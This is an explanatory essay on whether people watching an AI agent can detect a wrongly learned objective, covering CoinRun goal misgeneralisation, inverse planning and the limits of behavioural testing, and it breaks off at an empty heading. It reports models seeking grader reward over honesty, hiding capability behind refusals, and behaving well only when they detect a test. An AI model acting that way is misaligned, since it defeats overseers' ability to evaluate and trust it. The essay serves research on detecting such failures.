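# Can People Tell That an AI Agent Is Learning the Wrong Objective Just by Watching It?

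## What would it mean to catch a wrong objective by watching?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually changes so that it scores higher. Engineers have used these methods to train game players, robots and large language models. The score stands in for the intended objective, which is what the designers want the agent to pursue. Sometimes an agent learns a different objective that happened to earn the same score in training. This is misaligned learning, and it can be hard to see because the agent behaves well as long as the two objectives lead to the same actions.

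Whether a careful person watching the agent could notice a wrong objective depends on what there is to see, which in turn depends on how the agent learns its behaviour.

### How an agent learns

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains the basics with a bird looking for food. In each situation the bird takes an action, which leads to a new situation and perhaps a reward, such as a seed. The bird's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The reward function is the scoring rule. In the text's toy example, an agent loses 100 points for walking off a cliff, gains 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every other step, so the best policy is the shortest route that avoids the edge.

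A learning agent has to explore, taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, as well as exploit what has worked before. This makes its objective harder to identify by watching, because an exploratory action looks like any other but carries almost no information about what the agent has learned to pursue.

Training changes the policy gradually. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The agent plays through an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that actions which led to reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, describes the agent as acting at every step while the policy's numbers change less often. Training usually aims to maximise the sum of rewards, with a discount for each step of delay.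 At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. That small difference pushes trained agents towards direct routes, which let a viewer guess the destination.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of misaligned learning comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and the only source of reward is a single coin at the far right, with obstacles in between.

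Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where a coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. They called this goal misgeneralisation and presented their result as the first empirical demonstration of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is a poor proxy for what they want. A viewer who sees only behaviour cannot tell which of the two produced a wrong objective.

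The agent tends to run past the coin, but it still picks it up surprisingly often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the agent's route. Someone who saw the agent pick it up three times in a row might well conclude that nothing was wrong.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, later found examples outside reinforcement learning. In one, a language model was shown ten worked sums, each with two unknown quantities to ask the user about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. With a single score for each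 object, it was possible to predict about 90% of the time which of the two an agent would reach more often. So these agents behaved consistently enough outside training for there to be a pattern an observer could try to infer.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that some goal misgeneralisation may escape detection, but argues that the known examples are mild and that many depend on very simple systems. This seems a fair point about how much harm the examples suggest we should expect. It has less bearing on whether anyone would notice a wrong objective, since a mild error can be just as hard to see as a serious one.

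The most useful follow-up for an observer is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which sorts game levels by whether the wrong objective could show in the agent's behavior. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong objective is also best for the intended one, and distinguishing if at least one such policy is not. The paper also proves that wrong objectives can survive training. If scores run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, an agent that fails all of them but does as well as possible on the rest loses at most α on average. So if training accepts any average score within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong objective passes.

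In their experiments with ordinary training, the wrong objective persisted until distinguishing levels made up roughly 10% of levels in two games and about 1% in a third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to help greatly in CoinRun. When distinguishing levels are rare, training is less likely to correct a wrong objective, and people watching are less likely to notice it. If one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, a person who watches fifty has about a 60% chance of seeing none. Even a distinguishing level may not reveal the wrong objective. For example, a mouse that heads for the corner of a maze instead of the cheese will still eat any cheese on its path.

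### Three things an observer might be looking at

An agent that has the right objective but lacks the skill or knowledge to reach it has a capability failure. An agent may also be skilled but have the wrong learned objective, meaning the goal that best explains what it does, including in new situations. Shah and colleagues stress that attributing a goal in this way doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. Finally, an agent may do the right thing for the wrong reason, which looks like success.

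Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of visible failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner around a three-dimensional world. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before, but its learned objective was to follow the partner, so it kept following and incurring penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

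A current example of right behaviour for the wrong reason is a language model that works to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that such a model acts identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a run without safety training, on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

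A model's behavior can also make it look less capable than it is. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a small language model to behave differently under different labels. During training, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 40% to 63% under one label, while it learned to refuse the same questions under another. Someone who saw only the refusals would probably think the model didn't know the answers.

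### What watching alone allows

A person is just watching when she sees only the situations an agent meets and the actions it takes. She knows what the designers want, but she can't see the agent's internals or written reasoning, and she can't choose the situations.

This excludes most of the ways in which researchers have found wrong objectives. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test the researchers chose, and people who had watched only the training levels would have seen no sign of the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues also inspected the part of the network that estimates future reward, and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Also excluded are asking the agent what it is doing and reading its reasoning, although the o3 versions often wrote openly about their graders. Using invented documents to change a model's beliefs is even further from watching.

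The restriction is severe, but anyone who reviews a video or stands beside a robot faces it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) told people the robot's objectives and then put them in roughly this position.

Evidence from watching an agent adds up once it has finished learning, because its policy is fixed and each new episode is another sample of that policy. If the agent is still learning, its policy may have changed since yesterday, so earlier episodes may not reflect how it behaves now.

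Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid where the cheese was often but not always in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved at random, then went up or left with equal chance, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when that was convenient, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Its behavior changed in quick jumps separated by long plateaus. Had training stopped on the corner plateau, the mouse would have counted as misaligned. A viewer who raised the alarm then would have judged its current behavior correctly but failed to predict that further training would correct it.

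An agent that Shah and colleagues trained to chop trees first cut down nearly all of them, then went a long time with little or no reward before it learned to leave enough standing. In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. Training can also change a network without visibly changing what the agent does. Late in training, the mouse's network kept becoming simpler while its behaviour hardly changed.

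### Weighing what one sees

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to say how much an observation should count. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than another before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

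Suppose one person in ten at an office is vegetarian, and a new colleague orders the vegetable curry. The prior odds that the colleague is vegetarian are 1 to 9. If vegetarians always order a meatless dish and other people do so one time in five, the likelihood ratio is 5. The posterior odds are then 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. If the colleague orders a meatless dish again the next day, and that choice doesn't depend on the first, the odds become 25 to 9, or about 74%. If the lunches were instead at a restaurant that serves no meat, everybody would order a meatless dish, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would still be 1 to 9 after a year.

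Training levels with the coin at the far right are like that second restaurant. When the coin is moved, the ratio depends on whether the agent gets it. If an agent pursuing the coin would get it in 95% of levels (a figure assumed for illustration) and an agent that goes right would get it in 59% (the figure from the later experiment), then collecting the coin favours the intended objective by a factor of only 1.6, while missing it favours the wrong one by about 8. Dying in lava is weaker evidence of the wrong objective than running past the coin to the far wall, because an unskilled coin-seeker would also die in lava.

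Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing some goal rather than acting without one, in a small grid world where any open square could be the goal. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and was lost elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

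### Three levels of success

The least demanding test is whether a viewer notices that something is wrong with an agent. This is harder than it sounds, because the viewer has to weigh the intended objective against every alternative explanation, including clumsiness, and needs some idea of how common wrong objectives are. False alarms have to count against the viewer, because otherwise someone who objected to every agent would have a perfect record.

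Identifying which of two agents is learning the wrong objective is easier. The viewer knows that one of them is, so she would be right half the time by guessing. She only needs to notice a difference between them and understand the intended objective well enough to tell which agent is departing from it.

Naming the wrong objective requires much more, and is necessary to predict what the agent will do next. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the first results equally well. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it carried on to the right. Rules of thumb are little help. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, going by colour, but Brown and Young's maze agents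 usually gave more weight to shape.

Some learned objectives may have no simple description. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes of a game in which monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, the agent still collected more shields and fewer apples than it should have, though it did collect some apples. "It is after shields" would be a good description of that agent, but an observer relying on it would expect more shields than the agent actually collected.

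## How do people infer goals from actions, and when would that expose a wrong one?

To apply Bayes' rule to an agent's behaviour, an observer needs to know how probable each action would be under each goal the agent might have. For CoinRun, published success rates give rough estimates of these probabilities. Someone watching an unfamiliar agent has no such estimates. People have none for strangers in the street either, yet they constantly guess those strangers' goals and are often right.

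One explanation, called inverse planning, is that people get these probabilities by supposing that the stranger has a certain goal, working out what someone with that goal would sensibly do, and checking whether the stranger is doing it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduces the idea with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns round and runs the other way. She might have changed her mind about where she was going or finished an errand such as dropping off a letter, or she might be behaving erratically. A theory of how people understand actions should predict which of these a viewer will believe, and how firmly.

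### From a plan to a belief

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals. Each goal g has a prior probability P(g), which is how likely the observer thinks g is before the agent moves.

For every goal on the list, the observer rates each action available to the agent. The rating, written Q_g(s, a), is the value of taking action a in situation s if the goal were g and the agent did as well as it could from then on. In a maze where every step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, Q_g(s, a) is minus the length of the shortest route to g that begins with a.

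The observer then turns the ratings into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β·Q_g(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the actual probabilities, one works out the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total. The rationality parameter β is a number for how reliably the agent picks its better options. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where turning left begins a five-step route to its goal and turning right begins a seven-step route. At β = 1 the observer expects it to turn left 88% of the time. At β = 2 the figure is 98%, at β = 0.5 it is 73%, and at β = 0 the agent might as well toss a coin. (*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) and some other papers use costs in place of values, which puts a minus sign in front of β. The rule is the same.)

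Finally, the observer multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of every action seen so far:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Dividing by the total over all the goals gives the new beliefs.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested this on 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool. They used 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

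When the shortest routes to A and B overlapped, people rated the two goals about equally likely, and they changed their ratings only when the routes split. They also considered routes the alien could have taken but didn't. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. If the alien went around the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest moves fitted both goals equally well.

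The researchers tested three versions of inverse planning against a rule of thumb based only on the last move, which picks whichever goal the agent has just moved towards. In the simplest version of inverse planning, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change along the way, and in the third, the agent can visit one subgoal first. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

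| What people judged | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Subgoal allowed | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, partway along the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Afterwards, what the goal had been at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The task in the bottom row most closely resembles catching a wrong objective, because it asks what the agent will do somewhere new. In it, 23 people watched an alien travel to a marked triangle up to four times from different places, then judged which of two routes it would take from another starting point. If the alien kept bending its route through the same unmarked square, people came to expect the same detour again. Their confidence rose with each example and was higher when the detour was larger. They drew no such conclusion when a wall explained the bend,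 or when the detours had no square in common. So people can work out a goal nobody has pointed out, provided they see the same odd behaviour from several directions.

No single version of the model fit people's judgments best in all three experiments. People seemed to allow for changing goals in two of them and for subgoals in the third. The researchers calculated that the version people seemed to use in each experiment also best explained all the paths in that experiment, which suggests that people adapt their assumptions to what they see. Because the best version varied, inverse planning as a theory had more freedom to fit the data than any one column of the table suggests.

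### The missing lunch truck

The maze models assumed that the agent knew where everything was. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he had wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

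The model infers beliefs and desires together. Across 73 such scenarios, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their ratings of what he had believed. In a version where the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. In a version where walking takes no effort, they were 0.75 and 0.10.

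The 0.91 mostly reflects how well the model predicted differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back", and ratings of desire hardly varied within each type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions of desire for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.07). The correlation for its predictions of beliefs was higher, at 0.28.

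In a second experiment, 176 people couldn't see which of three food carts stood where, and had to work it out from the movements of someone who could. The model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91.

All of these participants had a much easier task than someone checking a trained agent. The experimenters told them that the agent had a goal and gave them a short list of possible places or foods, with no strong reason to favour any of them. They did not tell participants what the agent was supposed to do and ask whether it was doing it. The food-truck analysis also excluded five scenarios because a rational agent would not have behaved as shown. That is reasonable in a study of how people understand sensible behaviour, but trained agents don't always behave sensibly. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds that standard tests leave out social context,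 even for actions that people often do around others, such as fetching food.

### Are people only using quick cues?

The first row of the table gives reason to doubt that people do any planning at all. The rule "it's going to whatever it just moved towards" scored 0.96, against 0.97 for the best planning model. In the food-truck study, a formula based only on the direction of movement predicted people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78).

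The maze study produced a near-tie because most of the clips were easy, and every model gives roughly the same answer on easy clips. The rule of thumb failed on clips where the last move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not, such as those where the alien had ignored the gap. It did far worse at predicting new routes. In the experiment with the hidden carts, the movement formula reached only 0.61, even with 48 separately fitted weights.

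So cues alone don't account for people's judgments, but this doesn't mean that people run the calculation in their heads. Baker and colleagues explicitly say they are describing the problem people solve, not the mental steps they take to solve it. Someone could, for example, first guess roughly what the student wants and then use that guess to work out what he must have believed.

There is a little evidence about the steps people take. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, built a model called GenEA that includes the agent's body and the effects of gravity. They showed 60 people someone's first move with a set of toy blocks and asked which of two structures the person was building, or showed them the finished structure and asked what the first move had been. GenEA's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with their answers, a closer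 match than simple distance rules, a version without gravity or a commercial vision-language model achieved. People also answered faster when GenEA's ratings of the two options differed more (a correlation of −0.54), although nobody had asked them to hurry. That leaves about 70% of the variation in response times unexplained, and the study describes GenEA as an account of the problem people solve, not necessarily of the steps they use.

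When calculation and shortcuts give the same answer, it matters less which one people use to spot a wrong objective. If an agent runs past a coin towards a wall, for example, both calculation and the last-move rule favour the wall as its goal. But a viewer who went only by the last move would forget about the wall as soon as the next level began, and would never combine several weak pieces of evidence.

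### Agents that make mistakes

Under the formula above, an agent always knows the true value of every action but occasionally picks a worse one. This accounts for individual bad steps but not for the bad plans that real agents make.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows for mistakes in both planning and acting. Its simulated agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. It also sometimes does something it hadn't planned. In one puzzle, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door.

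As soon as the agent opened the first door, people watching recognised that it was after the red gem, even though they could see it would never get there. The standard formula instead lowered the probability of the red gem when the door opened and raised that of the yellow gem, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. Across 16 such puzzles, the new model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87, the highest of the models tested, though models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on puzzles where the agent's only mistakes were slips.

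People didn't treat a bad result as a sign of a bad goal, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to tell a capability failure from a wrong objective. But the agent's mistake in this puzzle was a very human one, since most people have locked themselves out of somewhere.

Limited attention is another ordinary failing. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tend to overlook certain objects, such as ice on the road. A driver who crosses the ice may not have taken it into account, and methods that assume full attention can misread such behaviour. From 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers could recover a tendency to overlook traffic cones better than a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that the drivers attended to parked cars anyway, so the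 tendency barely affected how they drove. The study involved no human observers, but people watching an agent can't infer a trait that hardly changes its behaviour either. Separating goals from gaps in knowledge is harder, even for an ideal observer.

### CoinRun by numbers

Suppose an observer of CoinRun considers two goals, "get the coin" and "go to the wall", and gives the second a prior probability of 0.1.

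While the coin sits at the wall, every move has the same value under both goals. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of the wrong goal stays at 0.1 however many episodes the observer watches.

Now suppose the character is on a flat stretch with the coin some way behind it and the wall ahead, and can step in either direction. This is a distinguishing situation. If each step reduces the total reward by 1, a step towards the wall has a value 2 higher than a step back for an agent that is after the wall, and 2 lower for an agent that is after the coin. With β = 1, β times the value difference is 2, so the first agent would step towards the wall 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time. The likelihood ratio is e², so each step towards the wall multiplies the odds that the agent is after the wall rather than the coin by about 7.4.

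| Steps towards the wall | Prior 0.1, β = 1 | Prior 0.01, β = 1 | Prior 0.1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The middle column shows results for an observer who trusts the training more. Making the prior ten times smaller delays detection by only about one step, which is a short wait if the observer is already watching a distinguishing situation. But if such situations come up once in a hundred levels and each offers a single revealing move, that extra step means watching another hundred levels.

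The right-hand column assumes the observer expects a clumsier agent. Each step is then weaker evidence of the agent's goal, because a clumsy coin-seeker might well have taken it. This matters most early in training, when an agent looks clumsiest.

The table probably overstates how quickly belief should rise, because it treats each step as a separate decision. The agents that Alanqary and colleagues describe plan once and then carry out several steps, so three steps in a row could all come from a single mistake. An observer who counted those steps as one decision would raise their belief only to 0.45.

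Viewers who see only whether the agent got the coin take longer to detect a wrong goal. At the success rates used earlier, each level with a moved coin multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong goal by about 1.8 on average. A viewer who starts by giving the wrong goal a probability of 0.1 therefore needs about nine such levels to reach 0.95. If the coin is moved in one level in a hundred, the viewer has to watch about 900 levels.

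An observer's ability to identify an agent's goal therefore depends on how many distinguishing situations she sees, not on how long she watches. Watching longer can still justify more confidence that the agent has the right goal. Suppose she begins with a 72% belief that the agent is a competent coin-seeker, 8% that it is a competent wall-seeker and 20% that it can't play. A hundred flawless ordinary levels rule out the last possibility, and the other two rise to 90% and 10%. She has learned that the agent can play, but nothing about which goal it has, and the probability of the wrong goal has risen too.

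Researchers who can choose the agent's environment can do much better. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats that choice as an experimental design problem, where the goal is to find the environments in which behaviour should reveal the most about the agent.

### Goals the observer never considers

If a goal isn't on the observer's list, its prior is zero, and multiplying by the likelihood keeps it at zero no matter how many times the agent runs to the wall. Most of the models avoid this problem by supplying the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) observes that Bayesian approaches typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, and instead has a computer write candidate goals as short programs. *AutoToM* (2025) automates a related step by proposing a model of the agent's mind and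 adjusting it as needed. Neither paper shows which goals a person would think of.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied that directly in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. In their study, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks.

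The model that came closest to people's guesses combines quick cues with planning. At each step it proposes a couple of words that would complete the letters already stacked, checks how well they explain all the moves so far, and keeps the best. If "ink" is taking shape, the model may propose "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because a player who wanted that P wouldn't have buried it. The best-fitting version keeps only two candidates at a time and scored 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical guesses. Weighing every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other, so the model still doesn't capture a good deal of what people do.

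In some rounds the first moves suggested the wrong word, and people kept that guess longer than versions of the model with more candidates did.

Someone watching a trained agent already knows the intended objective, so it is one of the few goals they consider. If people really keep only about two candidates in mind, they have room for perhaps one alternative, probably something the agent visibly does. They have a fair chance of thinking of "go to the wall", since the agent keeps ending up there, but seem less likely to think of "follow whoever is in front" or "prefer this shape to that colour". However, the model fitted people's judgments better when it gave unusual words a higher probability than their frequency in everyday text would suggest, so people may be fairly open to rare goals once they think of them.

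An observer who hasn't considered the agent's actual goal still has to explain its actions. In the maze study, the model with one fixed goal could account for detours only as extra noise in the agent's actions, and it fitted people's judgments best at β = 0.5, compared with 2 or more for the models with richer goals. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) describes the opposite tendency, which he calls "explanation by rationalization," where people attribute whatever beliefs and desires make an action look most sensible. Someone watching CoinRun might therefore decide that the agent hadn't noticed the coin, or was going to come back for it.

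A competent coin-seeker would take three steps away from the coin about 0.2% of the time, while an agent pressing keys at random would do so 12.5% of the time. An observer who considers only these two explanations would conclude that the agent is incompetent. If she had also considered that the agent's goal might be the wall, she would have had an explanation that makes the same three steps 68% likely. The agent clears every obstacle easily, which should make her doubt that it is incompetent, but Bayes' rule can't give her a goal she hasn't considered.

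## Can even an ideal observer separate a wrong goal from missing knowledge?

An observer who considers every possible goal, remembers everything she has seen and applies Bayes' rule without error could still fail to work out what an agent is pursuing. Different goals can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and an agent that does something odd may have an odd goal or may lack knowledge.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

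Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that this problem has no unique answer. In the extreme case, a reward function gives everything the same score. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the one being observed.

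*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses repeatedly from the same few actions and always picks the first one. This is perfect behaviour under any scoring in which no other action beats the first, including one where only the first action earns a point and one where all the actions earn the same. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the agent could keep doing the same thing under all of these scorings.

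Inverse planning gives the observer some reason to doubt the constant reward. It assumes that an agent picks better actions more often, according to a rule called softmax choice. Under that rule, an agent with four equally good actions picks each a quarter of the time, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking the first one ten times in a row. But this relies on an indifferent agent choosing at random, and a program with no preference among the four actions may well take the first one every time.

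Some ambiguities are harmless. If the designers double every reward, the best actions stay the same in every situation the agent could meet. The softmax formula depends only on the product of β and the value, so an observer can't tell an agent with doubled rewards from one that is twice as reliable. She doesn't need to, because both will behave the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious case in 1999. Suppose the designers add a point for every step that takes the agent closer to the coin and subtract one for every step away. Over a complete trip to the coin, these points add up to the same total whichever way the agent went, so the best route doesn't change.

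Other changes to the reward function look just as harmless but can change what the agent does. An extra point for every step makes no difference if all episodes last equally long, but in a game that ends when the agent touches the coin, it gives the agent a reason to delay. Rewarding the agent for reaching the wall instead of the coin makes a big difference, but only in levels where the two are apart. Someone trying to predict the agent needs to tell two reward functions apart only if the agent could meet a situation where they would lead it to act differently. If it couldn't, the observer can use either one to describe the agent.

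### Can good behaviour ever prove a good goal?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, builds a general argument about testing language models on this kind of ambiguity. The conclusion is that good behaviour in a test can't single out an aligned model. It can only show that the model belongs to a set of models that would all behave well in that test. The argument has three premises:

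1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
2. A model may respond to signs that it is in a test.
3. At least two possible models behave identically in the situations the evaluator sees and differently elsewhere.

If two models give every response the same probability in every situation the evaluator sees, then both are equally likely to produce any record she could collect. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so no analysis of the records can do better than guessing.

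An evaluator, like anyone who watches an agent, sees only some situations. The CoinRun calculation showed that the number she sees matters less than which ones she misses.

There is also evidence that a model can respond to signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, extra training so that it complied fully when a prompt was clearly a test, and behaved differently when prompts with the same meaning lacked the obvious signs. This shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. The proof doesn't require the model to respond to these signs. The CoinRun agent can't recognize a test, yet an observer who sees it only on its training levels still can't tell which goal it has learned.

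The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two models match inside the test and differ outside it, since a test can't separate models that match within it. The argument leaves open how probable the bad model is. Any record of lorries safely crossing a bridge is compatible with the bridge collapsing under the next red lorry, but that possibility is too improbable to justify avoiding bridges. In CoinRun, the alternative was a serious possibility because going right was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin. The argument therefore rules out certainty but not well-founded confidence. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that behavioural tests remain informative.

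The paper also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour in use can depart from its behaviour in the test:

V ≤ √(2·I)

Here V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action or set of actions between the two settings. I is the amount of information the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, I ranges from 0 (no clue) to 0.69 (certainty). If I is 0.02, no action can be more than 20 percentage points more likely in use than in the test. This is reassuring when the test closely resembles real use, but not when the coin has moved, because the model can tell with certainty from the coin's position that the level is new.

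Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with a grid world in which an agent must get past deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but half the layouts in deployment have none. One imagined agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another needs the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A third also has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, and it risks a shortcut through the lava when guardrails are scarce. All three pass the test. Even after the guardrails disappear, someone who sees an agent end up in the lava still has to work out whether it couldn't find its way or took a shortcut to save steps.

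### A different goal or a false belief?

What a person does depends on both what he wants and what he believes, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same action. If a taxi driver drives past the turning for the station, he may be running up the fare, or he may think that the next turning is quicker. Both look the same to the passenger.

To allow for this, the observer has to consider pairs, each made up of a goal g and a belief b about the world. If she starts out thinking that goals and beliefs are unrelated, the calculation from inverse planning becomes:

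P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(b) × P(a₁ | s₁, g, b) × P(a₂ | s₂, g, b) × …

The earlier calculation, in which the CoinRun character stood on a flat stretch with the coin behind it and the wall ahead, assumed that the agent knew where the coin was. Suppose the observer instead thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent wants the coin but believes it is at the wall, where it always was in training. With β = 1, such an agent would step towards the wall 88% of the time, and so would an agent that wants the wall.

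| What the observer considers | Before | After 3 steps towards the wall | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and knows where it is | 0.85 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Wants the coin but thinks it is at the wall | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wants the wall | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

After three steps she is almost sure that something is wrong. But however far the agent runs, her odds that the problem is the goal will never exceed two to one, because those are the odds she started with.

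To do better, the observer has to see what happens when the agent reaches the wall and finds no coin there. If it wants the coin, it should turn round and look elsewhere, as the hungry student did when the food truck he hoped for wasn't behind the building. An agent that wants the wall has no reason to move. If the agent stays at the wall in level after level, an observer could still insist that it wants the coin but can't learn that the coin has moved. The two descriptions would then predict the same behaviour in every situation, so she wouldn't need to choose between them to predict what the agent will do.

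The effort of getting information complicates the problem further. The psychologist Jara-Ettinger co-wrote a study in which 40 adults judged how much an explorer already knew about where treasure was on an island, based on whether the explorer first fetched a map. An explorer who skips the map may know where the treasure is, or may have no idea but find the map too far away to be worth fetching. One who picks it up may already know where to dig and have been passing the map anyway. An observer therefore needs to estimate what deters an agent from acting, as well as its goals and beliefs, and what deters a trained network may not be what a person would expect.

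People also have to choose among many beliefs that they could attribute to an agent. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) proposes that they favour beliefs that explain what the agent did, and scores a belief by its accuracy, its informativeness and whether it helped cause the actions. If this is right, it could be a problem for someone who is convinced that an agent has the intended goal, because whenever the agent does something strange, she can usually find a false belief that would explain it.

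### Inferring what a learner knows

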